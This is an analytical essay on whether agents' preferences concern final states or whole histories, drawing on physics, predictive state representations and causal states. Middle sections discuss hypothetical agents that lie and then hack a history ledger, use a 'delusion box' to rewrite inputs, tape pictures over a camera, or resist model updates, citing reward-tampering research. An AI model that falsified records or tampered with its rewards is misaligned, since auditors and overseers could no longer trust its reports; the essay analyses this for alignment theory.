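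Relativity raises a different difficulty because it has no unique present. Two observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now, so "the state of the world at the end" depends on the observer. For someone who walks past you at one metre a second, "now" in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, is about three days earlier or later than it is for you. In ordinary spacetimes this dependence barely affects the exact argument, because reversible laws allow the complete state on one observer's "now" to fix the state on another's. Each observer can convert a trajectory utility into a final-state utility, although their functions will differ.

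Relativity causes trouble for coarser preferences. Suppose an engineer wants two lamps, ten light-minutes apart, to flash once each at the same moment. In her frame of reference, her preference concerns a single instant. In the frame of a traveller moving along the line between the lamps at half the speed of light, the flashes happen nearly six minutes apart, so the same preference concerns two different times. In the debate over coherence, some people have taken relativity as a reason not to define utility on states at all. Others have replied that agents, like people, will reason in whatever terms suit the problems they usually face, and that those problems seldom involve relativity. This reply is a sensible forecast, but it implies that a preference may be about one state only because of how an agent thinks.

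### What the conversion leaves of the distinction

Ngo considers what would follow if all the physical objections failed. His example of a preference about trajectories is an author who wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. In any given year, the visible world may contain no reliable sign of whether anybody read it in an earlier year. He grants that if quantum mechanics is unitary, the exact state of the universe does contain the answer, but he gives two reasons to set this aside.

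One reason is that expectations about advanced AI should not depend on very low-level features of physics. This seems right, since an experiment confirming a collapse theory next year would give nobody a reason to revise a forecast about whether machines will gather resources. His other reason is that, if the technicality holds, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories. The function φ exists for every trajectory utility, including the one Shah builds to fit an arbitrary policy, so restricting utility to exact final states does not exclude even the twitching creature.

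In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates such a utility by converting the preference "never use my pinky finger" into one about the state of the world on 1 January 2050. It would set a condition on the speed of one air molecule, then on that of another, and so on for a googolplex more lines. He regards this as an irrelevant technicality. As far as anyone can measure, many different histories lead to the same state, and an agent could alter even a ledger of past events before the date arrives.

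Byrnes's imaginary condition gives the speed of a molecule to thirteen decimal places. If an error merely doubles at every collision, an error in the thirteenth place grows to a whole unit after about 43 collisions. An air molecule collides several billion times a second, so a backward calculation from these figures could trace the molecule for only about ten nanoseconds. Recovering a finger movement from years before would take an enormous number of further digits for every molecule involved.

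John Wentworth replied to Byrnes that the conversion is technically correct, but that his theorem assumes an agent that observes the entire state at every step. No real agent observes the positions of all the molecules, so a proper treatment would have to include uncertainty about the present state. Another commenter said that paths never merge in the world itself, but that they do in any model of it. A small nudge may grow into a measurable difference that nobody could have predicted, so a model of what an agent's choices reveal has to let some paths merge.

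These replies show that the exact state is the wrong one for the theorem, but not that an agent could not have the preference. Someone who wants never to use her little finger can act on φ without looking at any molecules, because she knows that if she keeps the finger still, the world will end in one of the states that φ ranks highest. She can pick out those states as "the states that follow from my never using the finger" instead of listing molecular speeds. But that short description mentions the history, and no one could find the long one, which doesn't, without starting from it. So the conversion gives her preference a new form without giving anyone a new way to understand or predict what she does.

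### Exact and coarse descriptions

The argument therefore shows that, for exact descriptions, if the laws are deterministic and reversible and the state covers the entire universe, including the agent, every trajectory utility equals some final-state utility. Under those conditions, calling a preference "state-based" does not distinguish it from any other preference given by a trajectory utility.

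A description that leaves out any detail of the present need not encode the past. Under reversible laws, fine-grained entropy, which takes account of every detail of the state, stays constant, while coarse-grained entropy, which counts nearby states as the same, usually rises. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the rise to the way a coarse description blurs trajectories that start close together and then move apart. Any finite description must eventually lose information about the past. If an agent makes a two-way choice every second, it has 2ⁿ possible histories after n seconds. A description made up of 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so by the 101st second at least two histories must end in the same state, whatever the facts are. A trajectory utility that ranks those two histories differently is not a final-state utility relative to that description. The distinction between preferring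 states and preferring histories therefore remains under every finite description, but which preferences count as preferences over states depends on which facts the description includes.

Physics might still single out a coarse description as the natural one. Riedel asks how someone who had only the complete quantum state of all the atoms, without knowing that some of them formed a coffee cup, could work out the large-scale alternatives. At present, experts pick the variables case by case, and the right choice changes with conditions, as when winter turns to spring. A recent proposal by Don Weingarten defines a unique set of branches at every moment, but someone has to set a free parameter in it. Another, by Jordan Taylor and Ian McCulloch, counts two components of the state as separate branches if simple operations can tell them apart and only very complex ones can make them interfere. It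 allows several incompatible ways of dividing the same state. Physics therefore provides a finest description, under which every trajectory utility is state-based, but there is no agreed rule yet for choosing a coarser one, under which some trajectory utilities would not be state-based.

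## Records, memories and the past itself

Suppose a designer wants the hall agent's state to show which door the agent used. She could add a variable D, defined as the door the agent came in by. She could put a register in the hall and have a porter write down each arrival. Or she could count the agent's own memory as part of the state. In the model, each choice splits "in the hall" into the same two states, and the agent behaves the same way under all of them as long as the porter is careful and the agent's memory is good. But D can't be wrong, whereas a visitor can edit the register and a blow to the head can change the memory. An agent that cares about D, one that cares about the register and one that cares about its memory may then act differently.

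### The ledger

In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Byrnes imagines caring about the state of a history ledger on 1 January 2050. He could do whatever he liked for 25 years, then hack into the ledger and change it.

For example, suppose an agent gains 40 if the ledger lists no lies by it on that date. It loses 1 for each year it tells the truth and 10 if it breaks into the ledger. Telling the truth for all 25 years gives it 40 − 25 = 15, and lying without touching the ledger gives it 0. Lying for 25 years and then breaking in gives it 40 − 10 = 30, so it lies and breaks in. A second agent has the same losses but gains 40 only if it has not lied. Telling the truth also gives this agent 15, but lying gives it 0, and lying and then breaking in gives it −10. It tells the truth, and it would not falsify the ledger even if breaking in lost it nothing.

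If breaking in cost more than 25, both agents would be honest. Byrnes considers the extreme case, in which nobody can breach the ledger. He concludes that we should then stop calling this a preference about the state of the world in the distant future, and treat the ledger as a way of building an agent with preferences about trajectories.

That correctly describes how the agent behaves while the lock holds, but its preference has not changed. Suppose that after ten years someone finds a flaw that lets the agent break in at a loss of 10. Staying honest for the remaining 15 years would mean losing 15, so the agent that cares about the ledger starts lying, while the agent that cares about its past conduct stays honest.

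The two agents also differ when a clerk mistakenly records a lie that was never told. The agent that cares about the ledger will pay up to 40 to remove the entry, while the agent that cares only about its conduct will pay nothing, even though removing the entry would make the ledger accurate. These predictions assume that nobody else acts on the ledger. If auditors read it and switch off liars, even the agent that cares only about its conduct has a reason to keep lies out of its entries.

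### The book and the song

Ngo gives the example of an author who wants her book to be read in each of the next thousand years. She cares about whether people read it, which no record can guarantee. As *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* notes, the evidence of earlier readers may have vanished, or someone may have faked it.

State augmentation handles the preference of Ngo's author with a single bit, b, which starts at 1 and becomes 0 permanently if a year passes in which nobody reads the book. After a thousand years, b is 1 if she got her wish and 0 otherwise, so her preference is a final-state preference relative to any state that includes b. But nothing in the world has to record b. A library's loan register comes close, but a clerk could forge a loan for a year when nobody read the book. That would satisfy an author who cared about the register, but not Ngo's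 author. Her memory can't hold b either, because she will be dead for most of the period.

Shah suggested another case to Ngo, in which a person wants to play all of a great song. She isn't satisfied with the prospect of playing only the final note while falsely believing that she has played the rest. When she reaches that note, she may feel just as pleased as if she had played every bar, but her preference shows in what she would choose beforehand, when she can compare the two prospects.

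### A planted memory

Suppose a drug gives a musician a vivid false memory of having just played the first half of a song. Ann, like the person in Shah's example, wants to have played the whole song. Beth wants to remember having played it. Clare wants neither, but she always likes to continue from the last bar she remembers playing.

If someone offers them the drug before the concert, Ann refuses and Beth accepts, because it would save her half the work. Clare also refuses. She doesn't remember playing anything yet, so she wants to begin at the first bar, and the drug would make her begin in the middle.

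If someone instead secretly gives them the drug, all three start from the second half. Suppose a friend then tells them what happened, and the memory stays vivid. Ann goes back to the beginning. Clare plays on because her preference depends on the memory, whether or not it is accurate. Beth also plays on, though she may wish her friend hadn't told her.

| | Accepts the drug beforehand | Starts again on learning the truth |
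|---|---|---|
| Ann, who wants to have played the song | No | Yes |
| Beth, who wants to remember playing it | Yes | No |
| Clare, who continues from where she remembers stopping | No | No |

So a preference that depends on memory, like Clare's, is different from a preference about the contents of memory, like Beth's. Clare's preference is memoryless relative to a state that includes her memory, although she doesn't value any memory for its own sake. Beth's is a final-state preference relative to the same kind of state. Ann's is neither, because playing the first half or taking the drug could leave her in the same state, yet she would want to continue if she had played and start again if she had taken the drug. She can't act on that difference until someone tells her which happened.

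Even an extremely clever agent may never find out that its memories have been altered. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring) studies agents with unlimited computing power whose memories are part of the environment, so that the environment can rewrite them. An agent can prove that a memory is counterfeit if it contains an action that the agent's own policy would not have taken. The environment can avoid this by letting the agent act for a while, erasing the later half of the new memories, changing the last observation that remains, and repeating the process. Every remembered action still fits the policy, and the number of alterations grows in proportion to the time elapsed.

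An agent with a reliable watch would notice the missing steps. Even so, Orseau and Ring argue, some environments could repeatedly swap the entire memory of certain agents without detection, because those agents eventually become predictable enough for someone to forge their past. They expect an agent that always seeks new knowledge to be harder to fool, since its actions are hard to predict, though their argument for this has a gap. For most agents, then, behavior after a good forgery reveals little about whether they value the past, and their response to an offer beforehand reveals more.

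### Memory as part of the state

Ngo notes in a footnote that when an agent can observe only part of its situation, modellers usually leave its memories out of the state. He thinks arguments about coherence have to include them, because of the shopper who visits a worse shop to compare prices. He also mentions the alternative of taking the agent's beliefs as the state. An agent that glimpsed the door in poor light might then be in the state "front with probability 0.8, side with probability 0.2".

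He prefers to put the memories into the state of the world, because this treats the agent less like a mind outside the world it acts on and makes more sense of questions about what happens after the agent dies. The thousand-year book's author needs to ask such a question, and a state made up of her beliefs would end when she dies. The belief version also normally assumes that the agent updates correctly on what it has observed, which rules out planted memories.

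Using beliefs as the state can also make rewards depend on how those beliefs are encoded. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) consider rewarding an agent according to its beliefs. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses only the numbers would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, even though the environment is the same. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent updates to its model.

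*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives its agent no memory apart from the state. Wentworth and Lorell add that to derive an agent that learns from evidence, they would probably give it a separate memory, so that its choices could depend on all previous states. With such a memory, the agent in the hall could choose its room based on the door it had come through, while the state remained "in the hall". Whether its choices then counted as inconsistent would depend on whether the memory was treated as part of the state.

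Memory can also be outside the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent observed something else earlier. For a reader who marks her place by folding a page, the folded page guarantees that she saw it unfolded. In one experiment, a learning program had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A version that could see the shortest path earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than a version that couldn't see it earned with 64.

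An observer can find out where an agent stores information by changing its surroundings. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes an experiment in which the analyst waits until partway through a run, then changes features of the environment that the agent might be using as a record. An agent that returns to its original course has been using internal memory, while one that continues from the changed state has been relying on the environment.

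### Tampering as a test

These examples suggest that an agent that falsifies a record when doing so is easy cares about the record, while one that refuses cares about what happened. An experimenter could apply this criterion by varying how hard it is to break in and checking whether the agent's honesty changes.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a general basis for experiments of this kind. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right, but slides the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, a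 mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left once it learns of the change.

The agent has to learn of the change, though. Kenton and colleagues note that most policies produced by reinforcement learning don't adapt after training ends, and would change course only if retrained. An agent that never breaks into a ledger may care about honesty, or it may never have discovered that it could break in.

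Even when it works, the test doesn't separate preferences over states from preferences over histories. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give agents a "delusion box" that lets them rewrite their own inputs. Suppose an agent wants rewards between 0 and 1, expects r without the box, and thinks the box exists with probability P. Trying the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent will use it once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), or two-thirds if r is 0.5. Ring and Orseau argue that a goal-seeking agent will use the box too, although its utility depends on its whole sequence of observations. This agent has a preference over histories, but they are histories of its observations, which the box lets it rewrite.

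Preferences about the present can also resist tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that collects diamonds and can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. A robot that wants the pictures to appear in its view will stick them there. A robot that wants diamonds to be in the goal area now has no reason to, even though its preference concerns only the present state. So the test shows whether an agent cares about a sign or about what the sign indicates, and either may lie in the past or the present.

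A sceptic can also object that "tampering" already assumes a description of the world. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its inputs if it changes the relationship between its observations and the "task-relevant features" of the state beyond the intended range. They acknowledge that the relationship between observations and the full state often stays the same. A camera with a picture taped over it still shows whatever is in front of it, and a hacked ledger still accurately shows what was last entered in it.

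The best reply starts from physics. *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2013) gives conditions for one system to be a memory of another. In its example, a turnstile turns as gas particles pass between two chambers, and someone has calculated the right count in advance and set a separate meter to show it. If we alter the particles slightly at the start, the turnstile will still be correct but the meter will not, so only the turnstile is a memory. A memory must match what it records across a range of cases, without adjustment, and despite small disturbances. On this view, an agent that breaks into the ledger and wipes it destroys a physical match between the ledger's entries and the lies, whatever the ledger was meant for.

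But Mlodinow and Brun's conditions don't determine what the ledger is a memory of. An "unerased" lie is one that the agent told and nobody later removed from the ledger. The ledger matches the unerased lies in every case, including those with a break-in, so it meets the conditions better as a memory of unerased lies than as a memory of all the lies told. Mlodinow and Brun also assume from the start that we can divide the world into a record and a system, and they let us choose which property of the system to read.

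The experimenter also needs evidence of "what really happened". *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) argues that we can trust records only if the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Without that assumption, a shoe we dug up and took to be Napoleon's would more probably be a random fluctuation than a relic. Even with it, the experimenter relies on recordings or witnesses to learn whether the agent lied, so in practice she compares a record that the agent can access with others that it can't.

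The two agents still differ despite the sceptic's objection. One avoids lies and the other avoids only unerased lies, so when break-ins are easy, only the first tells the truth for 25 years. Redescribing the world can't change how either agent behaves, but it can change which of them we describe as caring about the past, because whether a lie remains unerased is also a fact about history. And since no record is ever fully destroyed under reversible laws, an exact enough description of the final state would distinguish honest conduct from a successful cover-up, while a description of 2050 that includes only the ledger would be the same in both cases.

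## The state as whatever suffices to predict the future

Suppose the agent that lied for 25 years wipes the ledger so thoroughly that nothing anyone could do afterwards would reveal the lies. A forecaster would then make the same predictions whether the agent had lied or been honest. If one witness survived, her predictions could again depend on which history had occurred. This suggests that two histories lead to the same state if they support the same predictions, a definition that doesn't need a designer to choose the relevant facts. It is the strongest candidate for a state that the environment alone determines, because provably only one grouping of histories fits it.

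### Grouping histories by their predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, study machines that see only part of their environment. They use the word *test* for a planned experiment, which lists actions and observations in order: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, and so on. Write P(t | h) for the probability that the observations in test t occur, in that order, if the agent takes the actions in t after the history h. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

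P(t | h) = P(t | h′) for every test t.

A predictive state is a group of histories that give the same predictions about the future for every sequence of actions. These include sequences the agent would never choose, so the states don't depend on its policy.

Predictive states have Markov dynamics. Suppose h and h′ are equivalent, and after each of them the agent takes action a and observes o. Write hao for the longer history, and aot for the test that begins with a and o and continues with t. Then

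P(aot | h) = P(ao | h) × P(t | hao),

and the same holds for h′. The left sides are equal because h and h′ are equivalent. The first factors on the right are equal too, because "ao" is itself a test. So unless o was impossible, the remaining factors are equal, which makes hao and h′ao equivalent. The present state, the action and the observation therefore fix the next state. The present state and the action also fix the probability of each observation, so they fix the probability of each next state.

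Predictive states are also the coarsest grouping of histories that predicts as well as the full history does. If a group contained histories from two different predictive states, some test would have different probabilities after each, say 0.9 and 0. A forecaster who knew only the group would have to give the same number for both and would be wrong about at least one. So in any grouping that predicts as well as the full history, each group lies within a single predictive state, though a predictive state may be split into several groups. If none is split, the grouping is the same as the predictive states, so the coarsest one is unique.

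A predictive state may depend on events in the distant past and still be simple. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) describes a process that generates 0s and 1s at random, except that the 1s always come in unbroken runs of even length. After an odd number of 1s, the next digit has to be 1. Otherwise it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A forecaster who sees only the last ten digits, all of them 1s, can't tell whether the run so far is odd or even, and a longer window can fail in the same way. Yet there are only two predictive states, "odd" and "even", so she needs only one bit of information about the past.

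### Causal states and tests

The idea came from physics, where Crutchfield and Young proposed it in 1989 as part of *computational mechanics*, a theory of how much structure a random process has. The groups of histories became known as *causal states*. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, introduce the problem with an encyclopedia invented by Jorge Luis Borges, which sorts animals into those that belong to the emperor, stray dogs, those that have just broken a vase, and so on. They object that we learn nothing about animals from this scheme. They wanted groupings that match the natural divisions in a process, and they judged a grouping by how well it predicts.

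They measured the size of a grouping by the average information needed to say which group the process is in, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each group. The process with even runs spends two-thirds of its time in "even" and one-third in "odd", so its size is about 0.92 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no grouping that predicts as well as the causal states is smaller, and that any equally predictive grouping of the same size matches them except on histories whose total probability is zero. They add that without this result, anyone could make the internal states as elaborate as they liked while generating the same observations, and the amount of memory would no longer be a property of the process. State augmentation creates the same problem for claims about preferences. Physicists still use the definition. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies it to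 rows of magnetic spins.

In that theory nobody acts on the process. Barnett and Crutchfield extended it to systems with inputs by comparing the probabilities of future outputs for each possible sequence of future inputs. One of their examples, a device that repeats each input one step late, has two causal states because it has to store the last input. If the operator always presses 1, the device stays in one of them and stores no information. If she presses 0 or 1 at random, it stores one bit. The amount of memory in use depends on the operator, but the two states are the same whatever she does.

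Littman and colleagues came to tests through AI, where the usual method was to assume that an environment has hidden states and to keep a probability for each. Tests refer only to what the agent does and observes. We can picture their example as a token on a row of five squares that the agent can't see. "Float" moves the token one square left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. "Reset" puts it on the rightmost square. The agent sees 1 if it resets when the token is already there, and 0 otherwise.

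Just after a reset, another reset is certain to show 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and then gradually towards 0.2. The agent can recover the number of floats since the last reset from the predictions for two tests: "reset and see 1", and "float, then reset and see 1". Each number of floats gives a different pair of predictions, so there are infinitely many predictive states, although the token can be on only five squares. Littman and colleagues also proved that any environment with finitely many hidden states has a set of tests, no larger than the number of hidden states, whose predictions can be combined in weighted sums to give the prediction for any other test.

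The predictive state omits everything before the last reset, including how many 1s the agent has seen. An agent that wants to see exactly three 1s and then stop must therefore keep its own count. Barnett and Crutchfield assume that only prediction matters, so their uniqueness proof is no argument against caring about the count. The proof does give everyone the same state to compare such a preference with.

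### Two doors, dry and wet

Suppose a coin toss decides which door the agent in the hall uses. The agent sees the door as it enters, but nothing it observes later depends on the door. Walking to room A leads to room A, and walking to room B leads to room B, whichever door it used. Every test therefore has the same probability after "front" as after "side", so the two histories belong to one predictive state, "in the hall". The hall agent's preference depends on the door, so it isn't memoryless relative to the predictive state, while the preference of an agent that always wants room A is. Whether each preference is state-based here doesn't depend on a theorist's choice to include the door in the state.

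Now suppose it is raining, the side door opens onto a muddy path, and the agent has to come back through the hall after visiting a room. The test "go to room A, return to the hall, see wet footprints" has probability 0.9 if the agent used the side door and 0 if it used the front door. The hall therefore contains two predictive states, one for each door, and the agent's preference is memoryless relative to them.

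The agent wants the same things and makes the same choices in both cases, and only the weather differs. So whether a preference is memoryless relative to the predictive state depends on both the preference and the environment, and mopping up the footprints can change it. But people who say that capable agents have preferences over states usually mean to describe the agents, and they would not expect their claim to become true of the hall agent when it rained. The claim also rules out less in a world where actions leave more traces. If each door in the ten-door building left its own kind of footprint, all 1,024 policies, rather than just two, would fit some utility that depends on the predictive state and the room.

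Final-state preferences face a further difficulty because no future observations are left to predict when a process ends, so all complete histories fall into a single predictive state. A utility function over final predictive states therefore could not rank room A above room B. To apply Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to predictive states, one has to let the agent stay in the room and look around after its last choice, or add the last observation to the state. The environment requires neither addition, though both seem harmless.

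### What the agent observes and where it ends

The footprints separate the two histories only if the agent can see the floor. If its camera is fixed straight ahead, no test reveals the door, and the hall is one predictive state again, even in the rain. *Predictive* therefore means predictive of certain observations under certain actions. *What Is a Macrostate?: Subjective Observations and Objective Dynamics* defines causal states as the coarsest grouping that loses no predictive information, and describes them as giving optimal predictions of "our observables".

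Where we draw the agent's boundary matters even more. Suppose the hall agent is a robot that records on a disk which door it used. If we count the disk as part of the environment, then "read the disk" is an action and "front" is a possible observation, so the predictive state includes the door in any weather. If we count the disk as part of the robot, the predictive state leaves out the door in a dry building, even though the robot and the building are the same in both cases.

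*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices of this kind affect whether a system counts as an agent at all. It cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of her or of her surroundings depending on what she is doing. It also cites an example from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, in which a learning program contains a neural network and a random-number generator. We can draw the agent's boundary around the whole program or around only the last few layers of the network, and Jiang proved that the best policy can depend on where we draw it. The paper concludes that the choice of boundary is arbitrary, as are the choices of what counts as a goal, the source of an action and adaptation.

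Physicists have a similar problem with instruments. Barnett and Crutchfield note that a model built from measurements describes the measuring device and the measured system together, and they ask whether there is a natural way to separate the two. When it isn't clear which parts of a process are inputs and which are outputs, they suggest building a model for every possible division, then choosing one using prior knowledge or a principle such as simplicity.

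The best reply is Turner's, discussed earlier, that the agent's design and the dynamics of its task settle the matter. Against critics who split one state into many invisible ones, *MDPs are not subjective* uses the example of a program that plays Pac-Man by receiving the game screen and sending back a move. The number of states that the "game over" screen stands for depends on how the program encodes its inputs, which anyone can check. One critic imagined a student who records all her actions in a blog that nobody reads, so her histories never merge if the blog is part of the state. The predictive state handles both cases without a check on the encoding, because it merges copies of a state that have the same future and histories that differ only in a blog she will never see again. If she can reread the blog, it stays in the state, for the same reason as the robot's disk.

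Turner's reply works against distinctions that a critic invents, but it doesn't choose between two boundaries that both exist in the hardware. The robot has an interface between its processor and its disk, and another between its body and the building. In a dry building, its preference is memoryless relative to the predictive state for one interface and not for the other. Abel and colleagues show that several boundaries are often plausible, which is weaker than showing that the choice among them is arbitrary. They leave a formal proof to later work and mention one possible principle for choosing, which is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. We can at least find out how much depends on the choice by trying each plausible boundary. An agent that always wants room A, for example, has a memoryless preference under all of them.

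### Counting the reward

Littman and colleagues wanted to predict a system, not control it, so they didn't single out any observation as a reward. By contrast, the controller in *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) uses an *information state*, a summary of the past that suffices for choosing actions. The summary has to predict the cost of each step as well as the next summary. This is reasonable, because a controller can't minimize costs it can't predict, but it makes the definition of the state depend on the controller's preferences again.

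Suppose the doors leave no trace, but the agent receives a reward of 3 for visiting room A after the front door or room B after the side door, and 0 otherwise. If we count the reward as an observation, the test "go to room A and receive 3" has probability 1 after "front" and 0 after "side". The state now includes which door the agent used, although only the reward depends on it.

The same construction works for every trajectory utility u. We showed earlier that an agent can treat the increase in u at each step, u(h·t) − u(h), as its reward for that step. If these rewards are among the observations, two equivalent histories lead to the same rewards in every possible future. The total remaining reward is then the same after both, so the agent ranks the futures in the same way. Every trajectory utility is therefore memoryless relative to a predictive state that includes its own rewards, so requiring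 a utility to be "state-based" does not exclude any of them.

To block this, a defender can ask whether the agent would still observe the reward if it wanted something else. Suppose a machine in room A drops three coins for visitors who used the front door. The coins would drop even for a visitor with no interest in money, so they are part of the environment, and her state should include which door she used because that helps predict them. But if the 3 is only a number that a theorist wrote down to represent the agent's preferences, visitors can't observe it, and we should leave it out of the future that the state has to be sufficient to predict.

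I think this is the right line to draw, but it has awkward consequences for machines that learn. During training, a program that keeps track of the door may send the agent a number at each step. While the numbers arrive, they are observations, and the door is part of the predictive state. When training ends and the numbers stop, the door is no longer part of that state, even if the agent still wants the rooms it learned to want. Because the predictive state leaves out the reward, it may also be too coarse for planning, and what we would have to add depends on the preference.

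### Faint traces

Two histories are equivalent only if the probabilities are exactly equal. If the footprints dry and the probability of noticing them halves every minute, it falls from 0.9 to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ after an hour. That is still not zero, so the two doors still lead to different predictive states. The exception for histories with a total probability of zero doesn't apply, because each of these histories occurs half the time. In a real building, few differences disappear completely. If the agent could make any measurement, the exact predictive state would come close to the complete physical state of the world, and with states that detailed, "state-based" may exclude nothing.

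Even a crude sensor can respond differently to two floors that differ very slightly in brightness. A perfectly steady camera that reports brightness only in whole numbers will usually give the same reading for both. But real cameras are noisy, and the noise will push the reading down to the next whole number a little more often on the darker floor, so the probabilities of the readings will differ a little.

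Another remedy is to predict less far ahead. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that causal states are the smallest grouping only for the hardest task, predicting futures of every length, and that a forecaster who needs only the next few observations can often manage with fewer groups. In the wet building, the next observation from the hall is a room, whichever door the agent used, so predicting only one step ahead puts "front" and "side" in a single group. But once the agent is in room A, the probability that it next observes footprints is 0.9 after one door and 0 after the other. Two histories from the same group can therefore end up in different groups after the same action and observation. The coarser grouping doesn't have Markov dynamics, so it can't serve as the kind of state we wanted.

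The best reply is that such small differences don't matter. In the token example, 100 floats and 102 floats lead to different predictive states, but the probability of any test differs between them by at most about 10⁻¹⁰, and an experimenter would need more than 10¹⁹ trials to detect that. It would be perverse to say that an agent's preferences depend on history because it treats these two cases differently, or to insist that a good description must separate them. But we would then need to specify how small a difference must be before we ignore it.

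### Choosing a tolerance

Engineers have practical reasons to tolerate some error in prediction. Wolfe, James and Singh (2008), in *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, say that methods for learning exact predictive models can't scale to complex systems, and they begin to develop a theory of approximate ones. Subramanian, Mahajan and colleagues have developed the related idea of an *approximate information state*. *Worst-Case Control and Learning* gives a version that uses sets of possible outcomes instead of probabilities. The controller replaces the whole past with a summary. The summary is acceptable if, for every past and every action, the set of costs and next summaries that are possible given the whole past is within a tolerance ε of the set that is possible given only the summary.

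Tolerating small prediction errors can greatly reduce the number of states. If we accept errors of up to 0.01 in the token example, we can put all histories with 17 or more floats since the last reset in one group and predict a probability of 0.2 for each. The true probability for these histories is never above 0.209. With one group for each number of floats from 0 to 16, that makes 18 groups instead of infinitely many. The groups still have Markov dynamics, because a float from the last group leads back to it and a reset leads to the group with no floats.

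But the tolerance also affects which preferences are memoryless. Five minutes after the agent comes in, the probability of seeing its footprints has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two doors lead to the same state, so the agent's preference isn't memoryless. With a tolerance of 0.01, they lead to different states, so the preference is memoryless.

Even with a fixed tolerance, there may be no unique coarsest grouping. Suppose visitors arrive with dry, damp or wet shoes, and the probabilities of later seeing their footprints are 0, 0.08 and 0.16. If the probabilities within a group may differ by at most 0.1, we can put dry with damp, or damp with wet, but not all three together. Both groupings have two groups, and neither is coarser than the other. A visitor who wants room A if her shoes were dry, and room B otherwise, has a memoryless preference relative to the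 grouping that puts damp with wet, but not relative to the one that puts dry with damp. Requiring exact equality would avoid this problem, which arises because two numbers can both be close to a third without being close to each other.

One reply is to set the tolerance by how much the errors reduce performance. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that a controller that plans with an approximate information state loses only a bounded amount of performance, so a designer who knows how much loss she can accept can work back to a suitable tolerance. This is a good way to build a controller, but it measures the loss by the costs that the controller is supposed to minimize. An agent that cares a great deal about a faint trace will need a smaller tolerance than one that doesn't care about it. So the preference again helps to determine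 the state, through the tolerance.

A better reply for our purposes uses only the predictions. Shalizi and Crutchfield discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that simplicity usually trades off against accuracy, and that the patterns worth naming are those that save a lot of complexity for a small loss of accuracy. For states, this means looking for a wide gap between the differences in prediction that we ignore and those that we keep. Suppose that in the dry building, which door the agent used changes the probability of any later observation by at most a billionth, while in the wet building it changes the probability of one by 0.9. Then any tolerance between a millionth and a half gives the same answer for a given building, so two people who chose very different tolerances in that range would agree about whether the hall agent's preference is memoryless. While the footprints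 are drying, the difference passes through every size in between, and the two people may disagree.

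## The smallest state that a given preference needs

In the dry building, the predictive state leaves out the door, although the hall agent's preference depends on it. A state that is detailed enough for forecasting can therefore be too coarse for a preference. We can instead start from the preference and add to the state only what the preference requires. Haskell works this out for consumers whose tastes depend on their past.

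### Merging histories

Haskell's consumer lives for a fixed number of periods. In each period she is in some physical state, such as a boom or a crash, and chooses how much to consume. Her history lists the physical states and her consumption so far. A continuation plan sets out what she will consume now and in every later contingency. At each date she can compare any two pairs of a history and a plan, so we can ask whether she would rather face a given plan after a traumatic past or a happy one.

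Two histories merge if

- they lead to the same physical state,
- every continuation plan is exactly as good after one as after the other, and
- they still merge when the same consumption and the same next physical state follow both.

This definition groups histories by working backwards from the end, where two complete histories belong to the same group if they have the same utility. Haskell calls these groups *preference-augmented states*.

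The condition about next steps does not follow from the other two. Suppose a woman silently guesses heads or tails before a friend tosses a fair coin, and a correct guess is worth 1 to her. The rest of her evening is worth v, which depends on her plan but not on her guess. While the coin is in the air, any plan is worth ½ + v whichever way she guessed, so the two histories satisfy the other two conditions. But if the coin lands heads, the history in which she guessed heads is worth 1 more than the other. If we had merged the histories into a single state, "coin in the air", we could not work out her next state from that state and "heads". We would have to go back to the full history, which a state is meant to make unnecessary.

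### The coarsest state that works

Haskell proves that no coarser grouping supports recursive evaluation. Evaluation is recursive if the consumer can calculate a plan's value from her present state, today's consumption and the values the plan might have tomorrow. One rule combines tomorrow's possible values into a single number, and another combines that number with today's consumption. For ordinary discounted expected utility, the first rule is to average tomorrow's values, and the second is to multiply that average by a discount factor and add the utility of today's consumption.

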